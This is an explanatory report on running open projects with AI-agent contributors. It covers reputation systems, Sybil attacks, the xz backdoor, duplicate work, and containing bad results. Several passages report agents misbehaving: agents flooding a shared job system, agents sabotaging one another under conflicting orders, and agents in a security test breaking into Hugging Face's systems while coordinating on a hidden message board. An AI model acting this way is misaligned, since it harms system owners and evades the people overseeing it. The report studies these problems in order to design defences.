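Fake accounts can praise one another, so a project should give more weight to praise from trustworthy accounts. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) presents a method, designed for file-sharing networks, that does this by passing trust from account to account. Each account divides its trust among the accounts that have served it well, in proportion to its good experiences with them. The calculation repeats until the totals stop changing.

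In symbols, *c*ᵢⱼ is the share of account *i*'s trust that goes to account *j*, and *p*ⱼ is the share of the starting trust that the project gives to *j*. The project chooses a few pre-trusted accounts, such as its founders', and sets *p*ⱼ to zero for all the rest. Each round replaces the old scores *t*ᵢ with

*t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢ + *a p*ⱼ,

where *a* is the fraction of all trust that returns to the pre-trusted accounts.

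In a hypothetical network of five accounts, P belongs to the founder, A and B do honest work, and X and Y are fake accounts that praise only each other. P splits its trust equally between A and B, and A splits its trust equally between P and B. B gives 50% of its trust to P, 40% to A, and the remaining 10% to X because X once sent B something useful.

If *a* is zero, B passes a tenth of its trust to X in every round and none of it comes back, so X and Y end up with all the trust. If *a* is 20%, a fifth of all trust returns to P in each round, including trust that had reached the ring, so the trust B passes to X supports only a small score for the ring. The table also shows the case where B is a spy that does honest work to earn trust from P and A but passes all of it to X.

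| Account | No pre-trusted account | P pre-trusted, B honest | P pre-trusted, B a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| A | 0 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| B | 0 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| X and Y together | 1 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

When B is honest, adding fake accounts would not help the ring. Its total depends only on how much trust enters from outside, so 1,000 accounts would share the same 0.10. With the spy, X alone scores 0.30, more than the founder, though X does nothing useful.

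Kamvar and colleagues found the same strengths and weaknesses in simulations of networks with around 100 participants. When 40% of participants belonged to a ring that praised its own members and sent out fake files, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Roughly half of that 10% came from honest users' mistakes. The share of fake downloads rose to 28% when ring members sent out real files half of the time. A ring with spies had to provide 400 real downloads to cause 5,000 fake ones, while a ring without spies had to provide more than 1,000.

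EigenTrust gives newcomers a score of zero, the same as an account that has treated everybody badly, so nobody can escape a bad record by opening a new account. To let newcomers prove themselves, Kamvar and colleagues send 10% of requests to accounts with no score. They acknowledge that fake accounts could fill this pool and crowd out honest newcomers. Suppose a project reserves 20 reviews a week for newcomers, chosen by lottery. If ten honest newcomers enter alongside 1,000 fake accounts, each honest one will wait about a year on average for a review.

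### What mathematicians have proved

A reputation system needs pre-trusted accounts, or a similar starting point, to resist Sybil attacks. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation system can withstand them. As Traupman explains the result, a system is symmetric if reputations depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on how the accounts are labelled. An attacker can exploit this by making a fake copy of the entire network. The copy of the best-rated account has the same pattern of ratings as the original, so it must receive the same reputation.

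Systems that measure trust from a particular starting point can avoid this. One method limits how much trust each link between accounts can carry, and gives each account a score equal to the largest flow of trust that can reach it from the starting point. All the trust that reaches a fake account has to pass through the few links from honest accounts to the attacker. If those links can carry 0.1 in total, no fake account can score above 0.1. But 1,000 fake accounts may each score 0.1, so the project should not add their votes together. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* revisits a 2011 proof that some highly profitable Sybil attacks are unavoidable under three particular requirements, and finds that the result no longer holds under stricter definitions of the attacker's profit.

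In 2007, Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami proposed a different approach for systems that combine many people's ratings into a prediction. Their method gives each new rater a little influence. Suppose a project estimates a 60% chance that a contribution is sound, and a rater with an influence of 0.01 thinks the chance is zero. The estimate moves only 1% of the way towards zero, to 59.4%. When the project learns whether the contribution was sound, the rater gains influence if its opinion was more accurate than the earlier estimate and loses influence if it was less accurate.

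Since influence can't fall below zero, an account can never do more net harm than the influence it started with. If each new rater starts with an influence of 0.001, 1,000 fake accounts can do no more total harm than one completely wrong prediction. An account can earn influence with accurate ratings and then use it to give misleading ones, but the harm can exceed the earlier benefit by at most that starting amount.

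This guarantee also means that the system mostly ignores a newcomer's first ratings, even if the newcomer is an honest expert. Resnick and Sami later proved that any system with such a guarantee must discard some useful information from every honest rater, and must discard more if it has to withstand more fake accounts. Their method also requires the truth to become known eventually, so it would suit forecasts of whether a result will replicate much better than opinions about whether a result is important.

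### Agent, model or operator?

This theory assumes that whoever earned a record is still the one contributing under it. That is roughly true of people, but an operator can change an agent's model or instructions overnight and keep the account. Suppose an agent has 90 good outcomes and ten bad ones, which gives it a beta score of 0.89. Its operator then switches to a cheaper model that succeeds 20% of the time. After ten more contributions, two of them good, the score is still 0.83.

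The project can react faster by giving old outcomes less weight. If each new outcome reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, a long run of 90% success gives a score of 0.83, and ten contributions from the cheaper model lower it to about 0.45. However, an operator's old offences also fade faster, and a good record becomes less valuable because anyone can rebuild one fairly quickly.

An operator can also copy an agent. If 1,000 copies share one account, they can submit 1,000 contributions before the project learns that the first was bad. If each copy has its own account, the project starts with no record for 999 of them, even though they are all as reliable as the original. A sensible project would limit how much work an account can have awaiting a verdict, however good its record.

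An agent's reputation can also pass to someone who didn't earn it. The flaw in Moltbook's database exposed every agent's access token, including those of the agents with the highest scores, and Fortune (2026) reported that an attacker could have used the tokens to impersonate popular agents. An owner can also sell an account along with the agent's memory and instructions, so that even its writing style stays the same. Sales can have a benefit, though. Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which people who plan to leave have a reason to behave well until the end, because they can sell their good name. But the highest bidder for a trusted account may well be someone who wants to abuse that trust.

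A project could attach reputation to the agent's account, to the model it runs on or to its operator. Each predicts something different:

| Record of | Most useful for predicting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's account | The quality of similar work with the same set-up | The operator can copy the agent, change it or sell the account |
| The model | General competence and typical mistakes | The agent may misreport its model, and the record reveals nothing about its instructions |
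| The operator | Goals, care and willingness to fix mistakes | Operators can hide behind several names, and a large company may run very different agents |

The model's record is a good basis for a newcomer's starting score. In the analysis of 25,000 runs of research agents, the underlying model explained far more of the variation in behaviour than the software around it. But a model that works well for most operators will also work well for a malicious one, so penalties should fall on the operator, who can respond to them. If one agent fakes a result, the project has reason to recheck the work of the same operator's other agents. The account's history is still worth keeping, preferably with the model and a fingerprint of the instructions for each contribution, so that the project can see when either changed.

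Clarus, by Guo and colleagues, divides trust into separate parts, including identity, capability, permission and credit, and bases it on records of particular tasks instead of one overall number. That fits the problem well, because an agent can be excellent at running experiments and bad at interpreting them. Clarus also gives each participant a reputation variable for matching it with later tasks, but a project that relied on that variable alone would lose these distinctions.

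An operator's record is useful only if the operator has just one. Friedman and Resnick suggest a way to ensure this without revealing real names. A trusted intermediary verifies each person's identity and certifies one pseudonym per person for each community. The intermediary signs the pseudonym without seeing it, as if signing the outside of a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto the paper within. Standard encryption methods can do this electronically. People can still take part under other names, but everyone knows that those names are disposable and treats them with suspicion. In their model, this restores almost full cooperation without penalizing newcomers.

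The hard part is checking who each person is. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that trusted certification was the most commonly cited solution, but that Douceur gave no method for ensuring each party gets exactly one certificate. A passport check would be fairly reliable but would put off many volunteers. Events where anyone can collect one anonymous token in person would protect privacy better, but few people would travel to one to fix a bug. Either way, an operator could pay other people for the use of their certificates.

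### Schemes that projects can use now

Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of Ghostty, released a system called Vouch in February 2026. A project keeps a public list of people it has vouched for, and only they can do certain things, such as open pull requests. The project can also denounce people, which blocks them. Because maintainers decide who gets on the list, trust starts from a known point, as the theory recommends. Projects can also accept one another's lists, so established contributors don't have to start over at each one. But if one project vouches for people carelessly, every project that accepts its list may let in unreliable contributors.

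Ghostty uses Vouch itself, so a real project can run on it. There seem to be no published figures on how much slop it has kept out or how many good contributors gave up. Vouch also shifts some of the work to deciding whether to vouch for a stranger, which a maintainer still has to do. Fewer than half of the practitioners in Afroz and colleagues' survey were likely to adopt a requirement of this kind.

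Proposals for agent identity aim to connect each agent with somebody responsible for it. In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues proposed extending the systems that already let people log in to one website with an account from another. An operator would sign a digital statement authorizing a particular agent to act for them within set limits, and the agent would show it to any service it used. A project could then add each contribution to the right operator's record. Operators could still sign up under several names, so the project would also need a reliable way to check who they are.

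ERC-8004, a standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, went live in January 2026. It has one registry for agents' identities, one for feedback from those who have dealt with them, and one for independent checks of their work. A public blockchain makes bad feedback hard to delete. But registering another identity costs little, and owners can transfer an identity to someone else, so the two oldest problems with reputation systems remain. The standard's designers acknowledge that fake accounts can post fake praise, and they let each user decide whose feedback to count. This is consistent with Cheng and Friedman's result, but it means that each project has to build its own reputation system from the registry's data. The number of registered agents is weak evidence of use, for the same reason that Moltbook's count of 1.5 million was.

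Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that research agents may need reputations that others can verify cryptographically. Cryptography can prove which key signed a review and that the review hasn't changed since, but not that the reviewer was honest or that the agent now using the key is the one that earned the reputation.

GitHub plans to exempt some contributors from pull-request caps, using a much simpler kind of reputation. Account age, one of the signs it would use, is weak evidence because an operator can open 100 accounts today and leave them alone for a year. A merged pull request is somewhat better because somebody had to accept the work, though a single typo fix might qualify. Weak signs may be good enough for these exemptions. An exempt contributor can submit more pull requests but still can't change the project directly, so a wrong exemption wastes some reviewing time. The same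 signs would be a poor basis for letting somebody publish a release.

### Able newcomers and patient attackers

One objection to all these schemes is that they judge the sender instead of the work. In Afroz and colleagues' data, projects merged about two in five pull requests from one-time contributors, and a rule against strangers would have blocked all of those merged contributions.

Suppose a project receives 700 submissions from newcomers, 10% of them sound, and 300 from established contributors, 80% of them sound. Turning all newcomers away would cut the number of reviews by 70% but lose 70 of the 310 sound submissions, or 23%. That might be reasonable for one bad month. But if the project keeps turning newcomers away, and a fifth of the established contributors leave each year with nobody to replace them, about half will be gone after three years.

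The project can reduce this loss by using reputation only where it has no better way to judge the work. If Lean has checked a proof, the sender's record is irrelevant. Where people have to judge the work, the record can determine how long a contributor waits and how much evidence they need to provide, while the project reserves some reviews for newcomers. It should allot these reviews by operator rather than by account, since otherwise one operator could enter the lottery for them 1,000 times. These measures don't eliminate the disadvantage to newcomers, and Friedman and Resnick's proof suggests that nothing will while new names are free.

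The other objection is that attackers can behave well until they have enough trust to do real damage. In 2021 an account under the name Jia Tan began sending patches to xz, a compression program that most Linux systems include. Its sole maintainer was short of time. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same attacker, complained about slow progress and pressed him to share control. After about two years of useful work, Jia Tan was publishing releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan published one with a hidden back door, which would have let whoever had the right key run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it a month later while investigating why remote logins took half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux.

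A score based on past work cannot show that a contributor with a good record is about to do harm. An account with 500 good contributions and no bad ones has a beta score of 0.998, whatever it plans to do next. Kamvar and colleagues concede that EigenTrust does not deal with a participant who sends one virus in every 100 files. Resnick and Sami's limit would not help either, because it relies on each misleading rating doing limited harm, and a single back door can do far more harm than 500 patches did good.

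Agents make this attack cheaper. Somebody spent more than two years building Jia Tan's record, but a capable agent can produce sound patches for many projects at once. If a sound patch costs $20 in computing, a record of 50 costs $1,000, and an attacker could prepare 100 such accounts for $100,000. As agents improve, a record of competent work becomes weaker evidence of the intentions of whoever runs them.

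The best response is to limit the privileges a good record brings. Trusted contributors can get faster reviews or skip some routine checks, and granting permissions in stages can limit how much any one account can do. But changes to security code, the build process or the release need a full independent review, even when they come from the most trusted contributor. In xz, part of the back door was in the package that users downloaded but not in the public source code, so reviewers also need to check that the two match. Freund found the back door by examining how the program behaved, and that kind of check works equally well whether or not the contributor is trusted.

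## How can agents avoid duplicating and obstructing one another's work?

Even reliable contributors waste effort when several of them do the same thing. Suppose 100 agents each pick one of 100 tasks at random. The chance that one agent skips a particular task is 99%, so the chance that all 100 skip it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. On average, the agents cover only 63 tasks. In general, *n* agents choosing among *m* tasks cover

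*m*(1 − (1 − 1/*m*)ⁿ)

of them on average. It would take about 300 agents to cover 95 of the 100 tasks.

Agents that run on the same model probably do worse, because they tend to make similar choices. In Anthropic's test, 18 of 30 agents gave a code branch the same name, though they might not have gone on to write the same code. If the same share of the 100 agents, 60, picked one task and the other 40 chose at random among the rest, they would cover only about 34 tasks. In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

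When agents all make the same choice, they can also block one another. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote background programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

Duplicates are common on GitHub too. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) classified 600 rejected pull requests from coding agents and found that 142 duplicated another pull request. That was the most common reason for rejection among pull requests that a person had reviewed. Raskin and colleagues found far fewer, 76 in 1,786, but looked only at work that maintainers had called slop. The 142 also include some that may not be wasted work, such as a pull request that a maintainer combined with several others and then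 closed.

### 45 agents looking for security flaws

Anthropic compared the swarm of 45 agents from the opening section, which searched 15 open-source programs and shared a forum, with agents that worked alone. It pointed each independent agent at a different part of the code. With the Mythos Preview model, the results were:

| | Swarm | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
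| Tokens (fragments of text) generated | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| The same, counting only core directories | About 5 | 3.2 |

The swarm seems three times as productive partly because it searched more of each program. Roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the programs' core directories, and Anthropic had told the independent agents to look only inside those directories. Within the core, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. That comparison is rough because the swarm's token count includes tokens spent outside the core, and 21 flaws is a small sample.

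Much of the swarm's advantage therefore came from being free to look wherever flaws were easiest to find. The agents also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which may have helped. Anthropic doesn't report a third group that could search anywhere but couldn't communicate, so we can't tell whether the forum mattered. The model clearly mattered, because a swarm running Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

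### Up to 80 agents building a game

Searching for flaws is easy to divide among agents because one that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the others' work, but writing a program together is harder. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a browser-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository.

As swarms of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents grew, the share of pull requests they merged fell steeply. At 80 agents, the Sonnet swarm opened 876 pull requests and the Opus swarm opened 980, but both merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

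Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their pull requests, but they did so by working mostly alone. Anthropic measured how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents, and the typical agent running these models had written nearly all of its files itself. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high share of merged pull requests and a relatively large amount of shared code.

None of this produced a good game. The games ran too fast or too slowly for people, and their interfaces were baffling. Assigning roles to the agents or appointing one of them chief executive made little difference.

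Agents can avoid conflicts by each editing only their own files, but they may then write the same function several times. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents writing a program that translates the C language into machine code. They rewrote existing functions so often that he assigned one agent to merge the copies. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found more redundant code in agents' pull requests than in people's, yet reviewers were less negative about the agents' work. A project with a high merge rate can therefore still be accumulating duplicates.

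### Claiming a task for a limited time

The simplest way to prevent duplicate work is to let agents reserve tasks. An agent records its claim in a shared list, and the project accepts it if nobody else has claimed that task. The claim, often called a lease, expires after a set time unless the agent renews it. When the agent finishes, it marks the task as done. Carlini's agents claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents tried to add the same file, git, the software that tracks versions of the code, forced the second to choose another task.

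Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, simulated up to 32 agents working through a common pool of tasks. These are the results for 32:

| Rule | Completed work that repeated a finished task | Distinct tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 2.3 |
| Claims only | 64% | 3.8 |
| Claims and a record of finished tasks | 0% | 8.0 |

Claims alone help little because they only stop agents from doing a task at the same time. Once the first agent finishes and gives up its claim, another can repeat the task unless a record shows that it is done. The zero in the last row follows almost directly from the rules, because Sarkar's agents were simple scripts that always respected claims and checked the record.

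Wilson Lin of Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that in practice his agents held their claims too long, forgot to release them, or changed the shared list without permission. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three because most were waiting. Lin then let every agent read the list at any time, and had the system reject an agent's update if the list had changed since that agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still chose small, safe tasks and none took on the hard ones.

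In an open project, an operator can claim tasks and never finish them, out of carelessness or to hold up a rival. If a claim lasts *T* days and each claimant gives up with probability *q*, abandoned claims delay a task by an average of

*Tq* / (1 − *q*)

days, even if somebody else claims it the moment it is free. With one-day claims, the delay is one day if half of the claimants give up and nine days if 90% do. Shorter claims reduce the delay but may expire before an honest agent on a slow computer has finished.

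A project can limit the number of claims per operator, require a partial result before renewing a claim, and make an operator wait before reclaiming the same task. An operator with many accounts can get around the limit and the waiting period, and an agent can easily produce a partial result that looks convincing. It is safer to treat a claim as a right to be reviewed first than as a right to keep others out. If the claimant misses the deadline, the project can then review someone else's submission. Sarkar's task claims are voluntary in this sense, but he has not yet tested what happens when agents ignore them.

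### Searching the shared memory

An agent should check whether somebody has already done a piece of work before claiming it. Baggio says the shared memory in autoresearch@home is meant partly to avoid duplicate work. *Agora* (2026) describes a shared memory, stored in git, for independently scheduled research agents. It argues that a leaderboard is not enough, because agents also need to see failed approaches, open hypotheses and unverified claims.

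Agents that share records can still duplicate work if they check those records too early. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) examines a run in which four agents shared notes and a log of attempts while improving code modelled on libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Two of the agents built the same two features within 13 minutes of each other, and the second versions added nothing to the best score. In the first case, one agent had read the log only at the start of its session, before the other had submitted anything. In the second, one agent had announced its plan in the notes, but the other had last checked the list of notes before the announcement appeared.

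A project can reduce this problem by automating the search for related work, so that less depends on each agent remembering to look. When an agent tries to claim a task, the project's software searches for related claims and results and shows them to the agent. It searches again when the agent submits its work.

Shared memory may also make agents more alike, because they read the same notes. Several agents on EinsteinArena, for example, kept refining the same dead-end arrangement of spheres. To limit this, a project could show some agents the list of finished work but not which approach currently leads.

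The shared memory can mislead agents if unvetted contributors can write anything in it. An operator might claim to have nearly solved a problem so that others stay away, or add so many trivial notes that a search returns little else. Notes should therefore carry less weight until they link to code or logs, and limiting the number of notes per operator would help prevent flooding.

### Detecting near-duplicates

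A search for matching words will miss programs that do the same job in different ways, which software engineers call type-4 clones. *More Code, Less Reuse* found that agents produce these clones more often than people do. One way to detect them is to compare descriptions of what each submission is for, then run the most similar ones on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Comparing descriptions takes little computation, but comparing outputs is more reliable.

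Automatically rejecting submissions that match earlier ones would be risky. If the comparison wrongly matched two different pieces of work only once in 1,000 times, 63% of completely new ideas would be falsely matched at least once in a project with 1,000 earlier submissions. It makes more sense to group similar submissions so that one reviewer can read them together and choose the best.

Grouping also protects against two kinds of abuse. If a project always rejects the later of two similar submissions, an operator can block better versions by submitting a vague placeholder for every promising idea. An operator can also copy somebody's pending work and try to get it accepted first. The project can discourage copying by recording when each submission arrived and crediting the earliest one that contains the working result. But a copier can change the wording or the structure of the code, so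 the project also has to compare what the code does.

### Recording what failed

Most experiments fail, and if a project stores only successes, new agents can easily repeat the failures. On EinsteinArena, for instance, other agents can learn about a failed attempt only if somebody describes it in the forum.

*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) tests a more systematic method. After a failed attempt, a second agent reads the code and output and writes a short record. The record covers what the first agent tried, what happened, whether the fault was in the method or only its execution, how widely the failure applies, and what to try instead. Before the next experiment, an agent must accept or reject each record and explain why.

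On a set of scientific programming tasks, agents succeeded 31.6% of the time both at first and when they simply tried again. With one record of the failed attempt, they succeeded 36.8% of the time. They succeeded 44.7% of the time with three rounds of raw error messages and 47.4% with one record distilled from three failed rounds. These percentages would fit a set of 38 tasks, in which case agents with records solved two more tasks in the first comparison and one more in the second.

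Wang also built a bank of 43 records of failure and 15 of success from work on equations that describe waves. On three new problems, agents without the bank solved none, agents with the successes solved one, and agents with the failures solved all three. This suggests that records of failure can help agents more than records of success, but the bank held nearly three times as many failures, and the test covered only three problems.

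The most important thing to record about a failure is probably how widely it applies. An edit that fails with one learning rate may work with another, and a record that just says "doesn't work" would discourage anyone from trying. A good edit can also fail by chance. If its real gain is as large as one standard deviation of the variation between runs, it will still look no better than the old version in about 16% of single runs, and would be wrongly recorded as a failure.

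A list of dead ends also doesn't show an agent what to try instead. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) gave their team of agents and Karpathy's single-agent autoresearch the same starting script and the same list of failed directions. The team found seven improvements in 93 experiments, though one of the seven was a new measurement of the starting script. The single agent found none in 100, because it kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values. Some of the team's agents looked specifically for untested directions.

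Operators who compete for a reward have a reason to record false failures, which can keep rivals away from promising ideas. Failed runs are also easy to fake, because a broken script will produce one. The project should run the curator itself and require the code and logs from each failed run. A recorded failure should lower an idea's priority without ruling it out, and the project should retest a few failures at random. It should close a whole line of research only after more than one operator has recorded failures.

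Even honest operators can distort the record by leaving out failed runs. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) notes that some runs end without any result, and that researchers often average only the successful ones. If a failed run isn't recorded in the shared memory, the next agent may repeat it.

### Dividing a shared program

Some tasks depend on one another, so a list of claimed tasks isn't enough. Suppose one agent writes a function that looks up users and returns a list, while another writes code that expects a dictionary. Each part works alone, and git merges them without a conflict, but the program fails. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) measures failures of this kind, which happen when agents rely on out-of-date information about one another's work. Agents can avoid them by first agreeing on the interface between their parts, including what each function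 takes and returns.

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested how well agents do this without a planner. They wrote 155 pairs of requests for changes to real programs. In 70 pairs, the two changes have to share an interface. In the other 85, both requests alter the same code in conflicting ways, although a single careful solution can satisfy both. For agents running Claude Opus 4.8, both requests succeeded in this share of cases:

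| | Shared interface | Conflicting changes |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 86% | 62% |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 57% | 16% |

Telling the agents that someone else was working did not help significantly, and letting them message each other recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents usually wrote about the right things, but they read messages too late or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. Taking turns worked better, succeeding in around half of the cases, but with 100 agents, each might have to wait for 99 others. Mediratta and colleagues deliberately chose pairs of changes whose separate solutions fail when simply combined, so failure rates for ordinary pairs would be much lower.

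More specific messages may help. *CooperBench* (2026), another test of paired coding agents, reports far fewer conflicts when agents were instructed to announce the exact lines they would change. Scheduling work to prevent conflicts may help more. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compared three methods in nine scripted scenarios. Without coordination, only the scenario with unrelated tasks succeeded. Warning agents about collisions raised the number of successes to four, and a planner that scheduled conflicting tasks at different times raised it to nine. When agents worked at the same time, the warnings arrived after the edits had been made.

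Giving each agent different files prevents conflicts only if the agents start from the same version of the program. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, 2026) examined 167 pairs of pull requests that conflicted. In 79 of them, the two pull requests listed no file in common, probably because their branches started from different versions and git also compared older changes that neither list included. Subramanian was able to rebuild 48 of the 79 pairs without those differences, and all 48 then merged cleanly. A project can avoid many such conflicts by having agents update their branches before they submit.

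Lin eventually had planner agents divide the work. A planner breaks the goal into tasks and can hand part of it to another planner. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and reports back, without talking to other workers. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin writes that this system reached about 1,000 commits an hour while building a web browser. He also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors, because many agents could try to fix the same typo and get in one another's way. He accepted a small, steady number of errors and some overlap, and suggests a separate clean-up before each release.

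An open project can use a planner to assign tasks, but it can't make agents from unknown operators accept them. Such an agent may also change an interface to suit its own part and break everyone else's. The project should therefore keep interface files under the maintainers' control and test automatically that each part still conforms to them. Agents have sabotaged one another when their instructions could not all be satisfied, as in Anthropic's test with three programming languages. Recognising that the others had incompatible orders, explaining themselves in shared files and asking a person to decide helped them settle the conflict.

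### Different starting points

Carlini's 16 agents worked well in parallel while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix. But when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was one large task, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

He solved this with GCC, an established compiler. For each attempt, GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler handled the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve those remaining files. Because different agents had different files, they found different bugs. The method could miss faults that appeared only when two particular files were combined, so the agents had to search for those separately.

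A research project could do something similar by giving agents different datasets, earlier results or parts of a proof to begin with. But the benefit depends on whether the agents finish. Here is how many of 100 tasks 100 agents would complete on average:

| Share of agents that finish | One assigned task each | Random choice | 60 agents choose the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 63 | 34 |
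| Half | 50 | 39 | 19 |
| A tenth | 10 | 9.5 | 5 |

When most contributors drop out, assigning tasks is hardly better than letting agents choose at random, though it still helps if they would otherwise choose the same tasks. A project with many unreliable contributors should probably offer each one a short, random list of tasks to choose from.

An operator can abuse random assignment by opening accounts until one of them gets the task the operator wants. With 100 tasks, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new accounts will draw a particular task. This abuse matters most when the task is to check the operator's own work. Assigning tasks by operator rather than by account would prevent it, to the extent that the project can tell operators apart.

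### Repetition worth paying for

All of these methods can prevent useful duplication. If a problem is hard, several agents should attack it in different ways. Suppose a solution is worth $100, an attempt costs $5, and each approach has an independent 20% chance of success. The first attempt adds $20 in expected value. The second adds $16, because it matters only if the first fails. The seventh is the last that adds more than it costs, and only slightly more. For a routine task with a 90% chance of success, only two attempts are worth their cost.

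This calculation assumes that the attempts fail for different reasons, so the project should ask for rival approaches and check that they really differ. If the project can wait, it can also run the attempts one after another and stop when one succeeds.

An accidental duplicate is a poor substitute for a planned replication. In the libexpat run, two agents built the same feature, and the second filed its work as an independent confirmation. It had not seen the first version before submitting, but nobody had planned any differences between the two, so its work could easily contain the same mistakes.

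A project can also use the overlap between independent searches to estimate how many flaws remain, which it could not do if it had eliminated every duplicate. The independent agents in Anthropic's experiment found 21 flaws in the core code, and the swarm had found 12 of them, or 57%. If those 21 were a fair sample, the swarm's 133 or so core flaws were also about 57% of the total. The total would then be around 230, and the two methods together would have missed about 90. The true number is probably higher, since both were likely to find the easiest flaws first.

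If a project pays for repeated work, an operator whose agent finishes second has a reason to call the result a replication, and a dishonest agent can copy the first result and change a few digits. The project can avoid most of this by commissioning a fixed number of replications and rival approaches for each task in advance. Anyone who repeats the work without a commission can still submit it, but shouldn't expect payment.

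## How can a project limit and repair the damage from what gets through?

No mix of filters, verifiers and reviewers catches everything, so an open project will accept some bad contributions. A duplicate mostly wastes the time of whoever made it. A false result can do more damage, because other agents find it in the shared memory and build on it.

Suppose agents reuse each bad entry *k* times before somebody discovers it, and each reuse carries the error into a new entry with probability *r*. One bad entry then leads to *kr* more on average, each of those leads to another *kr*, and so on. If *kr* is below 1, the spread dies out after an average of

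1 + *kr* + (*kr*)² + … = 1 / (1 − *kr*)

bad entries, counting the first. If *kr* is above 1, the average keeps growing until somebody intervenes.

With *r* at 0.3 and *k* at 4, *kr* is 1.2, and one bad entry becomes about 32 after ten rounds of reuse. With *k* at 2, *kr* is 0.6, and the spread stops at an average of 2.5 bad entries. Even when *kr* is 1.2, about 60% of errors die out by chance if the reuses are independent, so maintainers can see this happen several times and wrongly conclude that the project is safe.

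Faster discovery can therefore matter more than stricter admission. Suppose a project admits ten bad entries a week and *kr* is 0.9. Those ten eventually become 100. Admitting half as many would cut the total to 50, while finding errors twice as fast, which halves *k*, would cut it to about 18. When *kr* is only 0.2, stricter admission works better because few errors spread. The two work equally well when *kr* is two-thirds.

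In the peer-to-peer network from the opening section, 23 agents took up one finding within hours. If that finding had been false, the error would have multiplied unless *r* was below about 4%. An agent can lower *r* by rerunning an earlier result before building on it.

Bad behaviour may spread in a similar way. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (William Anderson, 2026) describes two routes: agents can influence one another directly, or something in a shared environment can affect every agent that encounters it. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test in July 2026, some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. But it is unclear how much the others' hidden message board changed agents' behaviour, because they probably found it only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI cleared the board without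 realising what it was, and it came back. Deleting a bad entry may also achieve little if the agents still have the instructions or incentives that led them to produce it.

### Holding new entries apart

A project can keep new entries in a separate area until someone replicates or reviews them. Agents may read them, but the project's software rejects any submission that builds on one. This keeps *k* near zero while an entry waits. Results that can be checked exactly, such as Lean proofs, don't need to wait.

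Several language editions of Wikipedia similarly hide a newcomer's edit from readers until an established editor approves it. Chau Tran and colleagues studied 17 editions in 2022 and found that this was very effective at keeping low-quality edits from readers. It had at most moderate effects on how much people contributed, though there was some evidence that it discouraged those without accounts. The delay may do more harm in a project of agents, where a useful finding could otherwise reach other agents within hours.

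The waiting area also needs enough people or software to empty it. *Research-Native by Construction* reports that an earlier version of its platform never processed 47% of 800 proposed notes, and the oldest had waited 49 days. The paper concludes that nobody can tell whether a note is worth keeping when an agent writes it. Agents can now add working notes to their own project's memory without approval, as long as they state where each note applies and what evidence supports it. A project's findings can enter the store that other projects read only after the project has finished. The paper estimates that this leaves people with five to 15 decisions a week.

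These are internal figures from a platform whose developers control the agents, so an open project could expect far more proposals. It could still check only what everyone else will read and let each operator's agents keep their own notes freely. A waiting period without checking would achieve little, because a result doesn't become more reliable with time if nobody tries to repeat it.

### Withdrawing what rests on a bad result

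When somebody discovers a false result, the project has to find everything that used it. Science does this badly. Jodi Schneider and colleagues tracked citations of a clinical trial report that a journal retracted in 2008 because of falsified data. Of the 112 later citations whose wording they could examine, 107 did not mention the retraction.

A project can do better if it records dependencies as the work happens. On the platform in *Research-Native by Construction*, each run records which material it relies on and the exact version, along with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the content. An agent that revises a frozen plan has to give a reason, and the old version stays in the record, so the developers can tell which experiments ran under which version of a plan. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues likewise want laboratories to record where data came from when they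 capture it, instead of reconstructing its origin afterwards.

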